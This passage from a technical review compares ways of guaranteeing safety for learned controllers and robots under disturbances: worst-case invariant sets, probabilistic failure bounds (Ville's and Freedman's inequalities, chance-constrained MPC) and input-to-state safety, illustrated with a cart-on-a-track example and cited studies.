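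### Training against an adversary

A learned policy can acquire this kind of caution during training. In *Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2023) use neural networks to play the Hamilton-Jacobi game without a grid. An adversary network picks disturbances that lower the safety value, a protagonist network picks actions that raise it, and a third network estimates that value. The protagonist only moves as far from danger as possible, so it cannot perform a task on its own. Li and colleagues therefore train another policy that maximizes reward, with a penalty that keeps the estimated safety value from going negative.

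They first tried the game on a system whose invariant set has an exact formula, a body with a position and a speed, each between −2 and 2. The control can accelerate or brake the body by up to 1, and the disturbance by up to 0.5. At speed 1, the body needs a distance of 0.5 to stop without a disturbance, but a distance of 1 if the disturbance opposes the braking throughout. These stopping distances mean that momentum alone rules out about a sixth of the safe set, and the disturbance doubles this to a third. The learned set closely matched the true one.

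The trained policy reached zero constraint violations against the learned adversary on two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and flying a drone around a circle. The experiments used five random seeds. Two earlier safe reinforcement learning algorithms violated the constraints substantially under the same disturbances. Li and colleagues plot the violations as curves and give no counts. They also report considerable violations during training, so they restrict it to simulators.

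The absence of violations in these tests does not guarantee safety. The convergence proof covers systems with finitely many states and actions, but the two tasks have continuous ones, and the method handles them with neural approximations. If the adversary network fails to find the worst disturbance, the policy looks safer than it is. The penalty also enforces the safety condition only on average over sampled states, so the method shares some of the weakness of soft constraints.

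### A filter with a disturbance margin

The alternative is to leave the policy unchanged and build the bound into a safety filter. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) do this in *Safe Unicycle Navigation Among Multiple Obstacles Under Bounded Disturbances* for a simulated wheeled robot driving between round obstacles while a disturbance moves it sideways or forwards at up to 0.1 m/s. A learned policy outputs a speed and a turning rate. Fifty times a second, the controller solves a small optimization problem to find values close to these that satisfy one robust barrier condition per obstacle. As with other filters, the proof holds for any policy, including an unsafe one.

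In 50 simulated runs without the learned policy, Singh and colleagues' controller had no violations. When they removed the disturbance margin from the barrier conditions, about 30% of runs had a violation. Their formula for the random disturbances lets both components peak together and exceed the assumed bound by up to 41%, so some runs may have included larger disturbances than the theorem covers. Adding the learned policy in a different layout cut the average time to the goal from 13.3 to 8.5 seconds.

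The guarantee holds only while the optimization problem has a solution, and Singh and colleagues do not prove that it always will. Their barrier conditions restrict the robot's speed but not its turning. If the robot faces a nearby obstacle and the disturbance could push it into the obstacle, the barrier condition may require it to reverse while another constraint requires a minimum forward speed, which leaves the controller no admissible command. Singh and colleagues leave recursive feasibility, meaning that a problem solvable now stays solvable at every later step, to future work. A bound on the disturbance makes recursive feasibility possible, but the designer still has to build a controller that achieves it.

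### What the bound buys

An invariant set guarantees safety for an unlimited time, provided that disturbances stay within the assumed bound. Under unbounded noise, the probability that the system has remained safe falls with every additional hour.

With a bound, the designer also doesn't need to know the probability distribution of the disturbances. The Gaussian and Student-t winds differed by a factor of 5,600 in how often they pushed the cart more than 1 m. If both were bounded at 0.3 m, the recursion would give the same answer for each.

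The disturbances also don't have to be independent. The guarantee covers a wind that pushes the cart 0.3 m to the right every second for a year, and a driver who watches the controller and reacts in the way that is hardest for it to handle. For a learning controller, the most important case is probably model error. A model that underestimates the drone's drag in fast flight is wrong in the same direction every time the drone flies fast, so treating that error as independent noise would be a mistake. The worst-case calculation requires only a limit on how large the errors can get, regardless of how they are related.

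A bound also makes recursive feasibility provable, so a filter built this way always has a safe action to substitute for an unsafe proposed action, as long as the disturbances stay in W.

The benefit most specific to reinforcement learning is freedom to explore. Inside the invariant set, the agent can try any action, because the filter overrides only actions that could take the system out of the set. Oh and colleagues prove that filtering does not reduce long-run performance if the filter is perfect, meaning that it uses the largest invariant set and intervenes only when it must. They treat the filter as part of the environment, so an unsafe action has the same effect as its safe replacement. The filtered environment is still a Markov decision process, so standard algorithms keep their convergence guarantees. The best safe policy also remains available to the agent, because a perfect filter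 allows every safe action.

The theorem assumes that an invariant set exists, so it does not apply to the cart under Gaussian noise.

Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated car, for 100,000 steps of one task and 150,000 of another, with five random seeds each. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by a fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car reached a known safe state, such as a full stop. Training with this filter produced no violations, and the policies earned at least as much reward as the unfiltered baselines. The other filter used a neural network's estimate of the safety value and allowed some violations, but fewer than the baselines. A single simulated trajectory covers only one sequence of disturbances, and on a real car the first filter would have to account for every sequence that W allows.

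### The charge of conservatism

Critics of worst-case design usually object that the controller constantly gives up performance to prepare for a disturbance that may never come. *POLICEd RL* (Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr, 2024) cites robust control's tendency to be overly conservative in practice. Its method gives a learned robot policy a hard guarantee by assuming a deterministic environment, which amounts to shrinking the disturbance set W to a single point.

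Singh and colleagues quantify the complaint with two obstacles, placed so that, after a clearance of 0.3 m around each, a 10 cm gap remains for the centre of the robot. The robust controller needs about 17 cm, and the extra width it needs grows roughly in proportion to the assumed disturbance. In all 50 trials, the robot drove up to the gap and stalled. After the researchers trained a second policy to choose temporary goals, the robot drove around the obstacles and reached its destination in every trial with no violations, though there is no proof that this would work in another layout.

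Some conservatism comes from using one bound everywhere. Suppose gusts can push the cart by 0.6 m in the middle of the track, but walls shelter the outer part, so pushes there never exceed 0.3 m. A designer who uses 0.6 m throughout finds no invariant set, because the motor can move the cart by only 0.5 m. If the designer instead uses 0.6 m when the cart is within 0.4 m of the line and 0.3 m elsewhere, the whole interval is invariant again under the same wind. From the middle, the controller can aim at the line, and the cart ends up at most 0.6 m away. From farther out, it can aim for a point within 0.7 m of the line, and the cart stays on the track.

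Early theory already allowed the bound to vary, since Bertsekas lets the disturbance set W depend on the current state and action. Dependence on the action is useful for learned models, because a drone can then have a large error bound when it flies fast and a small one when it flies slowly. Singh and colleagues bound the disturbance at 0.1 m/s everywhere and vary only the margin in the barrier condition. The margin varies because the same drift changes the squared distance to an obstacle faster when the robot is farther away, and the controller phases the margin out where the obstacle is too distant to matter.

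A finer bound needs more evidence, because the designer has to justify a whole function rather than one number, including its values in places where nobody has measured the wind. Whether data can supply that function is a separate problem. In the sheltered-track example, a single push of 0.6 m near the edge would break the guarantee.

The theorem by Oh and colleagues compares the filtered policy with the best policy that is safe for the same set W of possible disturbances. If the designer doubles W out of caution, the invariant set shrinks and both policies get worse, but the theorem still holds. The theorem therefore does not refute the objection that the approach is too conservative, because it does not measure the performance lost by choosing a larger W.

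Some of the margin also protects the system between controller updates, which some designs leave out. The barrier conditions of Singh and colleagues assume continuous correction, but their controller updates every 0.02 seconds. They compare it with a controller that updates every 0.1 seconds and adds a margin for drift between updates. The second controller took longer to reach the goal, looped near it and turned more sharply around obstacles, but its guarantee covers those intervals.

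Reducing W makes the invariant set larger, or at least no smaller, but increases the chance that a real disturbance falls outside the bound. The recursion does not help the designer balance these effects, because it takes W as given and its guarantee does not cover disturbances even slightly beyond the bound.

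## The case for bounding the probability of failure

Worst-case analysis can't guarantee that a cart with a 0.5 m motor will stay on its 2 m track in a Gaussian wind with a standard deviation of 0.2 m. Yet if the controller always moves the cart as close to the line as the motor allows, it stays on the track for about 17 days on average, and the chance that it leaves during the first hour is about 0.24%. That is good enough for many purposes, and a drone that lands every twenty minutes for a new battery, for example, doesn't need a guarantee that lasts forever. Researchers who bound the probability of failure therefore still assume unbounded noise but give up guarantees over an unlimited horizon, which no policy can provide under such noise.

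They work with the exit probability over K steps, which in terms of a barrier function h is

P(h(x(k)) < 0 for some k ≤ K)

for a given starting state. On a one-dimensional track it is easy to compute. For a walking robot with dozens of state variables it usually isn't, so the designer needs an upper bound that follows from conditions a controller can check one step at a time.

### A bound built from averages

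The standard bound goes back to Harold Kushner's work on stochastic stability in the 1960s, which Cosner and colleagues recast for barrier functions in 2023. Suppose that h never exceeds some number B, and that from any state the expected value of h falls by at most c in one step. Define

W(k) = B − h(x(k)) + c(K − k)

Up to step K, W is never negative, because h is at most B. W also never increases on average, because the expected fall in h adds at most c at each step and the last term decreases by c. If the system leaves the safe set, h is negative, so W exceeds B.

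Ville's inequality now applies. To see why it holds, freeze W at the moment it first exceeds B. The average of the frozen process is still no higher than W(0), but it is at least B times the probability that W ever got that high. Dividing by B gives

P(exit within K steps) ≤ 1 − (h(x(0)) − cK)/B

The designer needs only the average change in h at each step. The noise distribution can have any shape and support, as long as that average is right.

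This generality makes the bound loose. For example, a cart starts on the line and has a motor strong enough to return it there every second. If h = 1 − x², the wind lowers the expected value of h from 1 to 0.96 within a second, so c is 0.04 and the bound reaches 100% after 25 seconds. Cosner and colleagues prefer a version in which the expected value of h may shrink by a fixed factor α per step, as in a barrier condition. The bound is then 1 − α^K · h(x(0))/B, or 1 − 0.96^K for the cart. Over 100 seconds, this bound is 98%, while the true exit probability is 0.006%.

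Much of the looseness comes from the choice of h. The function 1 − x²⁴ describes the same track, but typical pushes barely change it, and its expected value after a step is 1 − 5.3 × 10⁻⁶. The same formula then bounds the probability of failure over the 100 seconds at 0.05%. Both the 2023 paper and Cosner and colleagues' 2024 paper identify better functions of this kind as the way to tighten the bounds. This improvement depends on the disturbance having a thin tail, however. Under the Student-t wind with 3 degrees of freedom, the average of x²⁴ is infinite, so the second function gives no bound.

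A filter also has to compute the average correctly. If the controller aims at y, the expected value of h = 1 − x² after the push is 1 − y² − 0.04, so a filter that evaluates h at the aim point overestimates the average by 0.04, the variance of the noise. Cosner and colleagues (2023) subtract this gap. They simulated a four-legged robot on a path 7 m long and 1 m wide, with 50 trials for each of three controllers. They estimated the noise from 15 minutes of walking data. The corrected filter had the fewest and smallest violations, and the controller without a filter had the largest violations. In another test, a controller kept pushing a point mass towards the wall of a square. Over 500 simulated runs, a filter that accounted for noise had fewer and smaller violations than one that ignored it, but the theoretical bound was far above the observed failure rate.

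### Freedman's bound and the largest jump

Ville's inequality ignores the size of the noise. Cosner and colleagues (2024) replace it with an inequality due to the statistician David Freedman, which uses two more facts about each step: the standard deviation σ of h, and the largest amount J by which h can fall short of its expected value. With a = (h(x(0)) − cK)/J and v = Kσ²/J², the bound is

P(exit within K steps) ≤ (v/(a + v))^(a + v) · e^a

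Suppose h has an upper limit of 10, starts at 5 and has no expected decrease, with σ = 0.2 and J = 1. Over 100 steps, Ville's inequality bounds the probability of failure at 1 − 5/10 = 0.50. Freedman's inequality, with a = 5 and v = 4, gives (4/9)⁹ · e⁵, or about 0.10. A plain random walk with steps of this size crosses zero in about 1% of runs, so even the tighter bound is about ten times too high.

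| Steps | σ | Largest jump J | Ville | Freedman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.74 |

Freedman's bound is better for short runs and small noise. Cosner and colleagues prove that it is at least as tight as Ville's when Kσ² is at most J times the starting value and that value is at least 2.6 J below the upper limit (for c = 0). These conditions are stricter than necessary, as the fourth row shows.

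The Ville column stays at 0.50 however long the run because the bound requires that h never decrease in expectation. That condition cannot hold everywhere on a bounded safe set when new noise is added at every step. Where h is at its maximum, any disturbance lowers it, so c has to be positive, as it was for the cart. The column is therefore consistent with the theorem that unbounded noise eventually drives the system out.

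Freedman's inequality assumes a largest jump, J, even though the method was meant to avoid assuming a bound. This assumption is milder than the one in worst-case analysis because it limits only falls in h, and an error in J changes the guarantee less. Raising J from 1 to 2 cuts the worst-case guarantee from five steps to two when h starts at 5, but it raises Freedman's bound on the probability of failure within 100 steps only from 0.10 to 0.15.

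A designer can also apply it to unbounded noise by adding the probability that some jump exceeds J. If the jumps in h follow the Gaussian wind, this adds less than 0.01 percentage points over 100 steps. If they follow the Student-t wind, it adds more than 25 percentage points, which removes most of the benefit.

Freedman's inequality also works when h has no upper limit. Cosner and colleagues used this for a simulated two-legged robot that walks around a circular obstacle at three steps per second. The natural h is the distance to the obstacle, which can grow indefinitely, so Ville's bound does not apply. They estimated failure probabilities from 5,000 trials for different sizes of disturbance and compared them with the theoretical bound, which fell smoothly as the disturbance shrank. The disturbances came from a uniform distribution with a stated maximum, so the simulation did not test unbounded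 noise.

### A promise per step and a promise per run

A chance constraint requires that a condition hold with at least a stated probability. Engineers often impose one on each time step separately, because a single step is much easier to analyse than a whole run. But small risks add up over a run. If each step has an independent 1% chance of violating the condition, the chance of at least one violation in 100 steps is 63%.

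If violations at different steps are not independent, a bound on the probability of violation at each step only loosely limits the probability of a violation somewhere in the run. Suppose each step of a 100-step run has a 1% chance of violating the constraint. The same 1% of runs might violate it at every step, leaving 99% of runs perfectly safe, or every run might violate it exactly once, at a random step.

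The designer can close this gap in two ways. The first is to divide the allowed exit probability among the steps. If the violation probabilities of all the steps add up to at most 1%, the exit probability is also at most 1%, however the violations at different steps depend on each other. The second is to require the per-step limit to hold from every safe state, regardless of how the system got there. The survival probabilities then multiply, as in the proof about unbounded noise. For a 1% exit probability over 100 steps, both methods allow a violation probability of about 0.01% per step.

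### When the optimizer finds no plan

Stochastic model predictive control adds chance constraints to the planning problem. At each step, the controller searches for a plan whose predicted states satisfy the constraint with, say, 99% probability. If the noise is unbounded, such a plan may not exist at the next step.

Suppose the cart has a weaker motor that moves it at most 0.3 m per second, in the same Gaussian wind. To keep the chance of leaving the track in the next second below 1%, the controller has to aim within about 0.53 m of the line, which the motor can reach from up to 0.83 m away. If the controller aims 0.53 m out, the wind carries the cart beyond 0.83 m about once in 15 steps. At 0.9 m the cart is still on its track, but the best available aim point is 0.6 m out, where the chance of leaving is 2.3%. No action meets the 1% limit, so the optimizer finds no solution. A larger safety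 margin makes this rarer but can't rule it out.

Many designs keep a backup controller for when the original problem has no solution. It usually softens the constraint, so that violations are penalized but allowed, and steers the system back to where the original problem can be solved. Hewing, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) point out in *Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control using Indirect Feedback* that such recovery mechanisms usually lose the strict guarantee on how often the running system violates its constraints.

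One proposed controller needs no recovery procedure. As in tube model predictive control, it plans for a nominal state unaffected by wind and treats the real state's deviation from it as an error. The chance constraint becomes a fixed margin on the nominal state, wide enough to contain the error with the required probability. Each new plan starts from the nominal state predicted by the previous plan, and the measured position enters only through the cost function and a fixed correction rule. Since gusts cannot move the nominal state, an admissible plan now guarantees that another will exist one second later. The error obeys a simple linear equation, so the designer can compute the margin in advance from the mean and variance of the noise, which may be unbounded and correlated over time.

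For a cart whose correction rule cancels each error after one second, a 99% margin is 0.52 m, so the nominal cart stays within 0.48 m of the line. If the plan had the cart at 0.4 m but a gust pushed it to 0.9 m, the next plan still starts from 0.4 m and the rule adds a correction of 0.5 m, which the motor in this example can't deliver. Hewing and colleagues therefore put a chance constraint on the control too, and note that hard limits on the control generally require bounded noise. The guarantee excludes a real motor with a top speed for the same reason the continuous-time exception did.

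The 99% is also calculated before the run begins. Averaged over all the winds that might blow after the start, the cart has a 99% probability of being on its track at second 50, but a cart already at 0.9 m may have a much lower one. Fiacchini, Mammarella and Dabbene (2025) object to this in *Recursive feasibility for stochastic MPC and the rationale behind fixing flat tires*. A low probability of a puncture, calculated before a journey, doesn't help a driver who has just had one. They also find the approach inconsistent, because it rejects a bad state at the start of the run but accepts the same state later by planning from a fictitious one.

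The controller proposed by Fiacchini and colleagues always plans from the measured state. If no admissible plan exists, it enlarges the constraint set by a factor γ, with a penalty that keeps γ as close to 1 as possible. For the cart at 0.9 m with the 0.3 m motor, γ would be about 1.07. The controller could then guarantee a 99% chance of staying within 1.07 m on each side, instead of the original 1 m. Fiacchini and colleagues also discuss the alternative of keeping the original limit and accepting a higher risk, which here would be 2.3%. For linear systems with independent noise of known covariance, they prove under further conditions that the expected cost falls when the state is far out, and they conclude that the need to relax the constraint fades in expectation. It can't disappear completely while unbounded noise continues, since each new gust may require another relaxation, but the operator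 at least knows when the guarantee has been weakened.

A third repair, cited in both papers, limits the discounted sum of violation probabilities over an infinite run, so that later violations count less. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a constant 1% risk at each step adds up to 1, while the undiscounted sum is infinite. A finite limit can therefore cover an endless run, and the optimization problem can remain feasible under unbounded noise. The drawback is that a violation at step 500 counts less than 1% as much as a violation now, even though it does the same damage.

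### How much the designer must know about the noise

The most serious objection to all of these methods is that bounding the probability of failure requires knowing the tail of the noise distribution, where data are scarce. A designer who cannot justify a bound of 30 cm on the disturbance may be no better able to justify assuming that the noise is normally distributed.

Mestres and colleagues (2025) respond with conditions that require much less than the full distribution. They define a probabilistic control barrier function as a function h for which, at every safe state, some action keeps h(x(k+1)) ≥ αh(x(k)) with probability at least 1 − δ. The chance of staying safe for H steps is therefore at least (1 − δ)^H. They give four ways to verify the condition.

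The simplest way to bound the probability of failure uses Markov's inequality. If the difference h(x(k+1)) − αh(x(k)) never exceeds b and its average is at least b(1 − δ), then the probability that it is negative is at most δ. This doesn't require a bound on the disturbance, because the designer chooses h and can always give it an upper limit. But the average must be very close to the largest possible value.

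Cantelli's inequality needs the mean and variance and no limits of any kind. The average of the same difference has to be at least √((1 − δ)/δ) standard deviations above zero. For a track with a single edge and α = 0, this is how far inside the edge the controller has to aim. The distances for noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 m show what it costs not to know the tail:

| What the designer knows | Distance for 1% per step | Distance for 0.01% per step |
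|---|---|---|
| the noise is Gaussian | 0.47 m | 0.74 m |
| the noise is Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 0.52 m | 2.6 m |
| only the mean and variance | 2.0 m | 20 m |

The reply works mostly for weak guarantees. A designer who wants a 1% exit probability over 100 steps needs the clearance in the right-hand column, and 20 m is no use on a track that extends only 1 m either side of the line. Strict guarantees with a practical amount of clearance still depend on assumptions about the tail of the disturbance distribution.

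The other two conditions use recorded samples of the noise and add a confidence level, since the samples might be unrepresentative. The Hoeffding condition requires the sample average of the difference to exceed a threshold by a margin. The scenario condition requires an action that would have worked for every recorded disturbance. It assumes nothing about the distribution except that the samples are independent, but it needs h and the dynamics to have a convenient shape. For a 10% risk per step with 99% confidence, 113 samples are enough. By the same formula, the cart would need about 200,000 samples for a 1% exit probability over 100 steps with 99% confidence, which would take more than two days to record at one wind reading per second.

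Mestres and colleagues simulated a four-legged robot subject to Gaussian sideways noise in a corridor 1 m wide. They ran 400 trajectories for each method and setting. They compared the four filters with the earlier martingale filter, which constrains only the average of h.

| Filter | Noise level at which no admissible action remains | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Markov | 0.03 | 3.5 ms |
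| Cantelli | 0.16 | 3.8 ms |
| Hoeffding | 0.13 | 3.9 ms |
| Scenario | 0.21 | 80 ms |
| Martingale | 0.25 | 3.5 ms |

The martingale filter tolerated the most noise, but only the other four filters met the prescribed probability. In general, the filters with fewer violations ran out of admissible actions sooner. The test was lenient, though, because with δ = 0.1 over 20 steps, the theory guarantees only that 12% of runs stay safe, and those four filters did far better.

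Like Freedman's inequality, the Hoeffding condition is sharper but requires a bound, in this case a known finite range for the noise terms in h. Gaussian noise has no such range, so strictly speaking the theorem does not cover this simulation.

The researchers also tested the Hoeffding filter on a real four-legged robot, which had to cross a slanted 3 m ramp covered in slippery plates. They first recorded 5,000 steps on the course to measure the disturbance. The robot consistently slid out of the safe region both without a filter and with an ordinary barrier filter that assumed no disturbance. With the Hoeffding filter, it succeeded in four-fifths of the test runs.

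Knowing the variance of the errors is not enough if they are biased. In the example with h = 5 and σ = 0.2, suppose an unmodelled bias lowers h by another 0.05 per step on average, a quarter of a standard deviation. Over 100 steps, the bias lowers h by 5, its entire starting value, and both Ville's and Freedman's bounds rise to 1. A designer who knows about the bias can include it in c or correct for it, but the bias of a learned model, such as the underestimated drag in fast flight, may go unnoticed.

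### Training policies to a failure probability

The 2026 paper by Mestres and colleagues on humanoid and aerial robots constrains the failure probability during training, instead of using a filter to correct actions after the policy has chosen them. The robot must stay in its safe set for the whole episode with probability at least 1 − δ. The method doesn't need a formula for the noise, because it estimates everything it needs from simulated episodes.

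At each training update, the algorithm computes a change to the policy using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. If this change would use up the remaining safety margin too fast, the algorithm substitutes the closest change that would not. This applies the idea of a control barrier function to the policy's parameters instead of the robot's position. The paper proves that, if the first policy is safe, then with high probability the constraint violation stays below a limit throughout training. The limit depends on the bias of the estimates and on the number of simulated episodes.

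Mestres and colleagues trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to walk, squat and crawl, and a small Crazyflie drone to fly between targets while avoiding moving obstacles. To stay in its safe set while squatting, the humanoid had to keep its base at least 0.4 m above the floor. The drone had to stay 0.1 m away from obstacles and from the edge of its arena. Each training run used between 500 and 800 million simulated steps, and the training curves average five random seeds.

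For walking, the new method committed substantially fewer violations than plain PPO and eventually earned a comparable reward. For squatting, it was safer than two established constrained methods and performed at least about as well. PPO with a penalty for unsafe states matched the new method only when the penalty weight was well chosen, and the right weight varied greatly from task to task. The trained policies ran on the real robots without further training, and the drone avoided obstacles that approached it.

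The experiments do not guarantee the failure probability that the theory describes. Training directly on whether the whole episode was safe tended to stall, perhaps because the signal was too sparse. Mestres and colleagues therefore used a running cost that limits the expected number of unsafe steps per episode to δ. Since the chance of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed the expected number of them, this limit would imply the original constraint. But they also discounted later steps by a factor of 0.99, which worked better in practice but weakens the guarantee. For a ten-second episode of 500 steps with δ = 0.1, their formula for the loss gives an upper bound of about 3 on the exit probability, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1.

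The theorem also requires an impractical number of episodes. This number grows with the number of parameters in the policy, and the hidden layers of the squatting policy alone contain more than 160,000. If each component of the gradient estimate has magnitude at most 1 and the permitted sampling error is 0.1, the theorem requires hundreds of millions of episodes per update. The experiment used 4,096 parallel simulations of 24 steps each. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments do not satisfy some of the theorem's assumptions and that the guarantees are loose compared with the safety they observed.

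Even a version without these gaps would bound the probability of failure only under the simulator's noise. During training, the researchers randomized pushes, friction and sensor errors over ranges they chose, and a constraint learned from those episodes covers a real floor only if the simulator produces similar floors often enough.

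## The case for limiting the harm of a violation

A bound on the exit probability treats all exits alike. A cart that rolls 2 cm past the end of its one-metre range and returns a second later counts the same as one that rolls 2 m past it and stays there. A third group of researchers accepts that violations will happen and tries to make them small, brief or rare on average. In *Input-to-State Stability in Probability*, Culbertson, Cosner and colleagues (2023) start from the theorem that unbounded noise eventually drives a system out of any bounded set and look for weaker guarantees that are still possible.

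### A breach in proportion to the disturbance

Input-to-state safety guarantees that the system stays in an enlarged version of the safe set. The enlargement grows with the disturbance and vanishes when there is none. *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018) develops the idea in continuous time, and Cosner and colleagues give a discrete-time version in their 2024 paper. The controller chooses its action so that the barrier value h is expected to keep at least a fraction α of its current value, and no disturbance lowers h by more than δ below that expectation. Together these conditions give

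h(x(k+1)) ≥ αh(x(k)) − δ

If h is at least −δ/(1 − α) now, then one step later it is at least −αδ/(1 − α) − δ, which equals −δ/(1 − α). The system therefore never leaves the set where h meets this bound.

With α = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, this lower limit is −0.5. For the cart with h = 1 − |x|, pushes of up to 5 cm can therefore never carry the cart more than half a metre past the end of its track. At that distance, the controller moves the cart back by a tenth of the breach, or 5 cm, which cancels the largest possible push.

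The half-metre figure assumes that every push has full strength and points outward. The same inequality covers pushes that vary, and a push from j seconds ago adds at most 0.9^j of its original size to the breach. If one gust throws the cart 0.8 m past the edge and the wind then stops, the breach is at most 0.72 m after one second. This limit halves in about seven seconds (0.9⁷ is 0.48) and falls below 10 cm after twenty.

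A smaller α makes breaches shallower and shorter. With α = 0.5, the 5 cm pushes cause a breach of at most 10 cm, which halves every second once the wind stops. But the motor then has to undo half of any breach in one second. The filter also lets the cart approach the edge faster, so breaches may become more frequent.

A designer who knew that no push exceeds 5 cm could have prevented the breach by never aiming closer than 5 cm to the edge. Input-to-state safety is useful when the designer doesn't know that limit. The controller follows the same rule whatever the wind does, and δ appears only in the analysis. If the largest push is 10 cm instead of 5 cm, the guaranteed limit on the breach rises from half a metre to one metre, whereas a robust invariant set built for 5 cm guarantees nothing. *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2021) explicitly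 assumes that the disturbance is bounded, which is still necessary, but the designer doesn't need to know the bound in advance.

Limiting the harm of a violation also suits learned models. In *A Control Barrier Perspective on Episodic Learning via Projection-to-State Safety* (2020), the disturbance may depend on time, state and action, so it can include model error. As learning reduces the model's largest error, the guaranteed limit on the size of a violation shrinks too, and the designer doesn't have to redo the proof.

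The proportionality holds only while the motor can offset the wind. At the deepest point of the breach, the controller has to move the cart by δ every second. If the motor can move the cart only 0.5 m per second and the wind can push it outward by 0.501 m per second, the breach can grow without limit. The guarantee therefore has the same threshold as the robust invariant set for this cart.

Below that threshold, the guaranteed limit can be very pessimistic. Cosner and colleagues simulate the system x(k+1) = 0.99x(k) + d(k), with h = x and random disturbances of at most 1. The guaranteed limit on the breach is 100, but the long-run standard deviation of x is at most about 4.1, since that of the disturbances is at most about 0.58. They therefore extend Freedman's inequality to bound the probability of a breach larger than a chosen size. For a run of 100 steps that starts at the edge of the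 safe set, the worst case is a breach of 63, but by their formula the probability of a breach larger than 30 is at most about 3.4%.

### Disturbances that the controls cannot cancel

The wind and the motor both move the cart directly, so a strong enough motor could cancel any known push. Control theorists call such a disturbance matched. A gust that hits a drone from the side is unmatched, because the propellers push only along the drone's own axis. The drone has to tilt before it can resist the gust, and tilting takes time.

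In *Input-to-State Safe Backstepping*, Cohen, Ong and Ames (2026) construct barrier functions for this case using a method called backstepping. They first assume that the controller can set the drone's tilt directly, and find the tilt that would keep the drone safe. They then reduce the barrier value by a penalty for the difference between the real tilt and the desired one.

The same construction works for a cart with momentum, whose motor changes only its speed. Write h₁ for the distance to the edge, v for the speed and v* for the speed that a safe controller would choose at that position. The new barrier function is

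h = h₁ − (v − v*)²/(2μ)

where μ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose the cart is 0.2 m from the edge and should be moving inward at 0.1 m/s, but is moving outward at 0.3 m/s. With μ = 1, the penalty is 0.08 and h is 0.12. Since h never exceeds h₁, a limit on how negative h can become also limits how far the cart can go past the edge.

The controller then raises h faster than the ordinary barrier condition requires, by an extra rate of a²/ε. Here a measures how strongly a disturbance can change h at that state, and ε is a constant the designer picks. In the simplest version of the theorem, a disturbance of size δ causes a breach of at most εδ²/2, so doubling the disturbance quadruples the limit on the breach. A smaller ε reduces the breach but requires stronger corrections. If a is greater than εδ everywhere on the boundary, the system never leaves the original safe set.

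The theorem holds only for disturbances below a stated size. The permitted breach can also be too large to be useful. Suppose a robot has to avoid a pillar with a radius of 0.5 m, and h is its distance from the pillar's surface, counted as negative inside the pillar. The lowest possible value of h is −0.5, at the pillar's centre, so a guarantee that permits a breach of 0.5 m would not rule out any position. The main results also assume unlimited control inputs. Cohen and colleagues point out that with limited inputs, their test for a valid barrier function is necessary but no longer sufficient. They demonstrate the method in simulations of a pendulum and a drone that moves in a vertical plane.

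### When the noise has no bound

Input-to-state stability, an older property, limits a system's distance from a desired state to the sum of two terms. The first depends on the starting point and decays over time, and the second grows with the largest disturbance. Gaussian noise has no largest disturbance, so the second term is infinite.

Culbertson and colleagues use an average measure of disturbance size, such as the root mean square, instead of the largest disturbance. Their property, input-to-state stability in probability, requires the distance limit to hold throughout K steps with probability at least 1 − ε. The designer can choose any finite K and any positive ε, but the limit may grow as K increases or ε decreases.

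To prove the property, the designer needs a function V that measures the squared distance, or something like it, and satisfies

E[V(x(k+1))] ≤ (1 − r)V(x(k)) + φ

for some r between 0 and 1. Here φ is the amount that the noise adds on average. If the motor can halve the cart's distance from the line every second and the wind has a standard deviation of 0.2 m, then V = x² satisfies this with r = 0.75 and φ = 0.04. Culbertson and colleagues rescale V so that it never rises on average and then apply Ville's inequality.

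The resulting limits are loose. For a cart that starts on the line, the formula in the proof guarantees a 99% probability that the cart stays within 2.4 km of the line for ten seconds. A formula of Kushner's, which the paper uses for its robot, reduces this distance to 6.3 m. The true figure under Gaussian wind is about 0.75 m. Culbertson and colleagues acknowledge that the bound in their proof may be very weak and say they chose clarity over tightness.

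Another theorem in the paper is more useful for limiting harm. It shows that a system with such a V keeps returning to a bounded region with probability one, and it bounds the average time until the next return. If a gust leaves the cart 2 m from the line, the cart takes at most 3.3 seconds on average to get back on the track. The calculation uses only the variance of the wind, so the bound is the same for the Gaussian and the Student-t wind. Knowing the variance is enough to bound the average length of a breach, although it was nearly useless for predicting how soon the first one would come.

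Culbertson and colleagues tested the approach on two gaits of a simulated two-legged robot with seven links, drawing the ground height at each step from a Gaussian distribution. For both gaits, the probabilistic analysis allowed rougher ground than an earlier worst-case analysis had. Over runs of ten steps, the theoretical probability of staying near the normal gait fell quickly as the ground got rougher, but the robot kept walking on all the ground that the method allowed.

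The researchers cut off the noise distribution at three standard deviations, so the experiment did not use unbounded noise. The walking model describes how one step leads to the next and is defined only near the normal gait. Far from that gait the robot may fall, and then the model has no next step to average over.

### Slack in a safety filter

A disturbance can also leave a safety filter without any admissible action. The designer can prepare for this by adding a slack variable s, which is at least zero and loosens the barrier condition to

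h(y) ≥ αh(x) − s

where y is the point at which the controller aims. The filter pays a penalty for using slack, so it breaks the condition only as far as the penalty makes worthwhile. This problem has a solution in every state, because a large enough s permits any action.

Cosner and colleagues note that input-to-state safety can be used to analyse the effect of slack. In the inequality for h, slack acts like an additional disturbance. If it never exceeds S, the breach is at most (δ + S)/(1 − α), but showing that such an S exists is difficult. Suppose the cart is at the edge, a steady, known wind pushes it outward by 0.15 m each second, and its worn motor can move it back by only 0.1 m. Even at full power, the filter can aim no closer than 5 cm past the edge, so it needs 0.05 of slack. With α = 0.9, it needs 0.1 of slack once the cart is half a metre out. The slack keeps growing as the cart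 moves further out, so the breach has no limit even though the filter uses full power throughout.

The form of the penalty also affects whether the filter allows avoidable violations. Suppose the cart has a strong motor and is at the edge in still air, and the learned policy's action would move it 0.5 m outward. A filter that minimizes the squared change to the action plus 100 times the squared slack lets the cart go about 5 mm past the edge, even though the motor could have kept it from crossing. A steep enough penalty proportional to the slack itself prevents such a breach whenever an admissible action exists.

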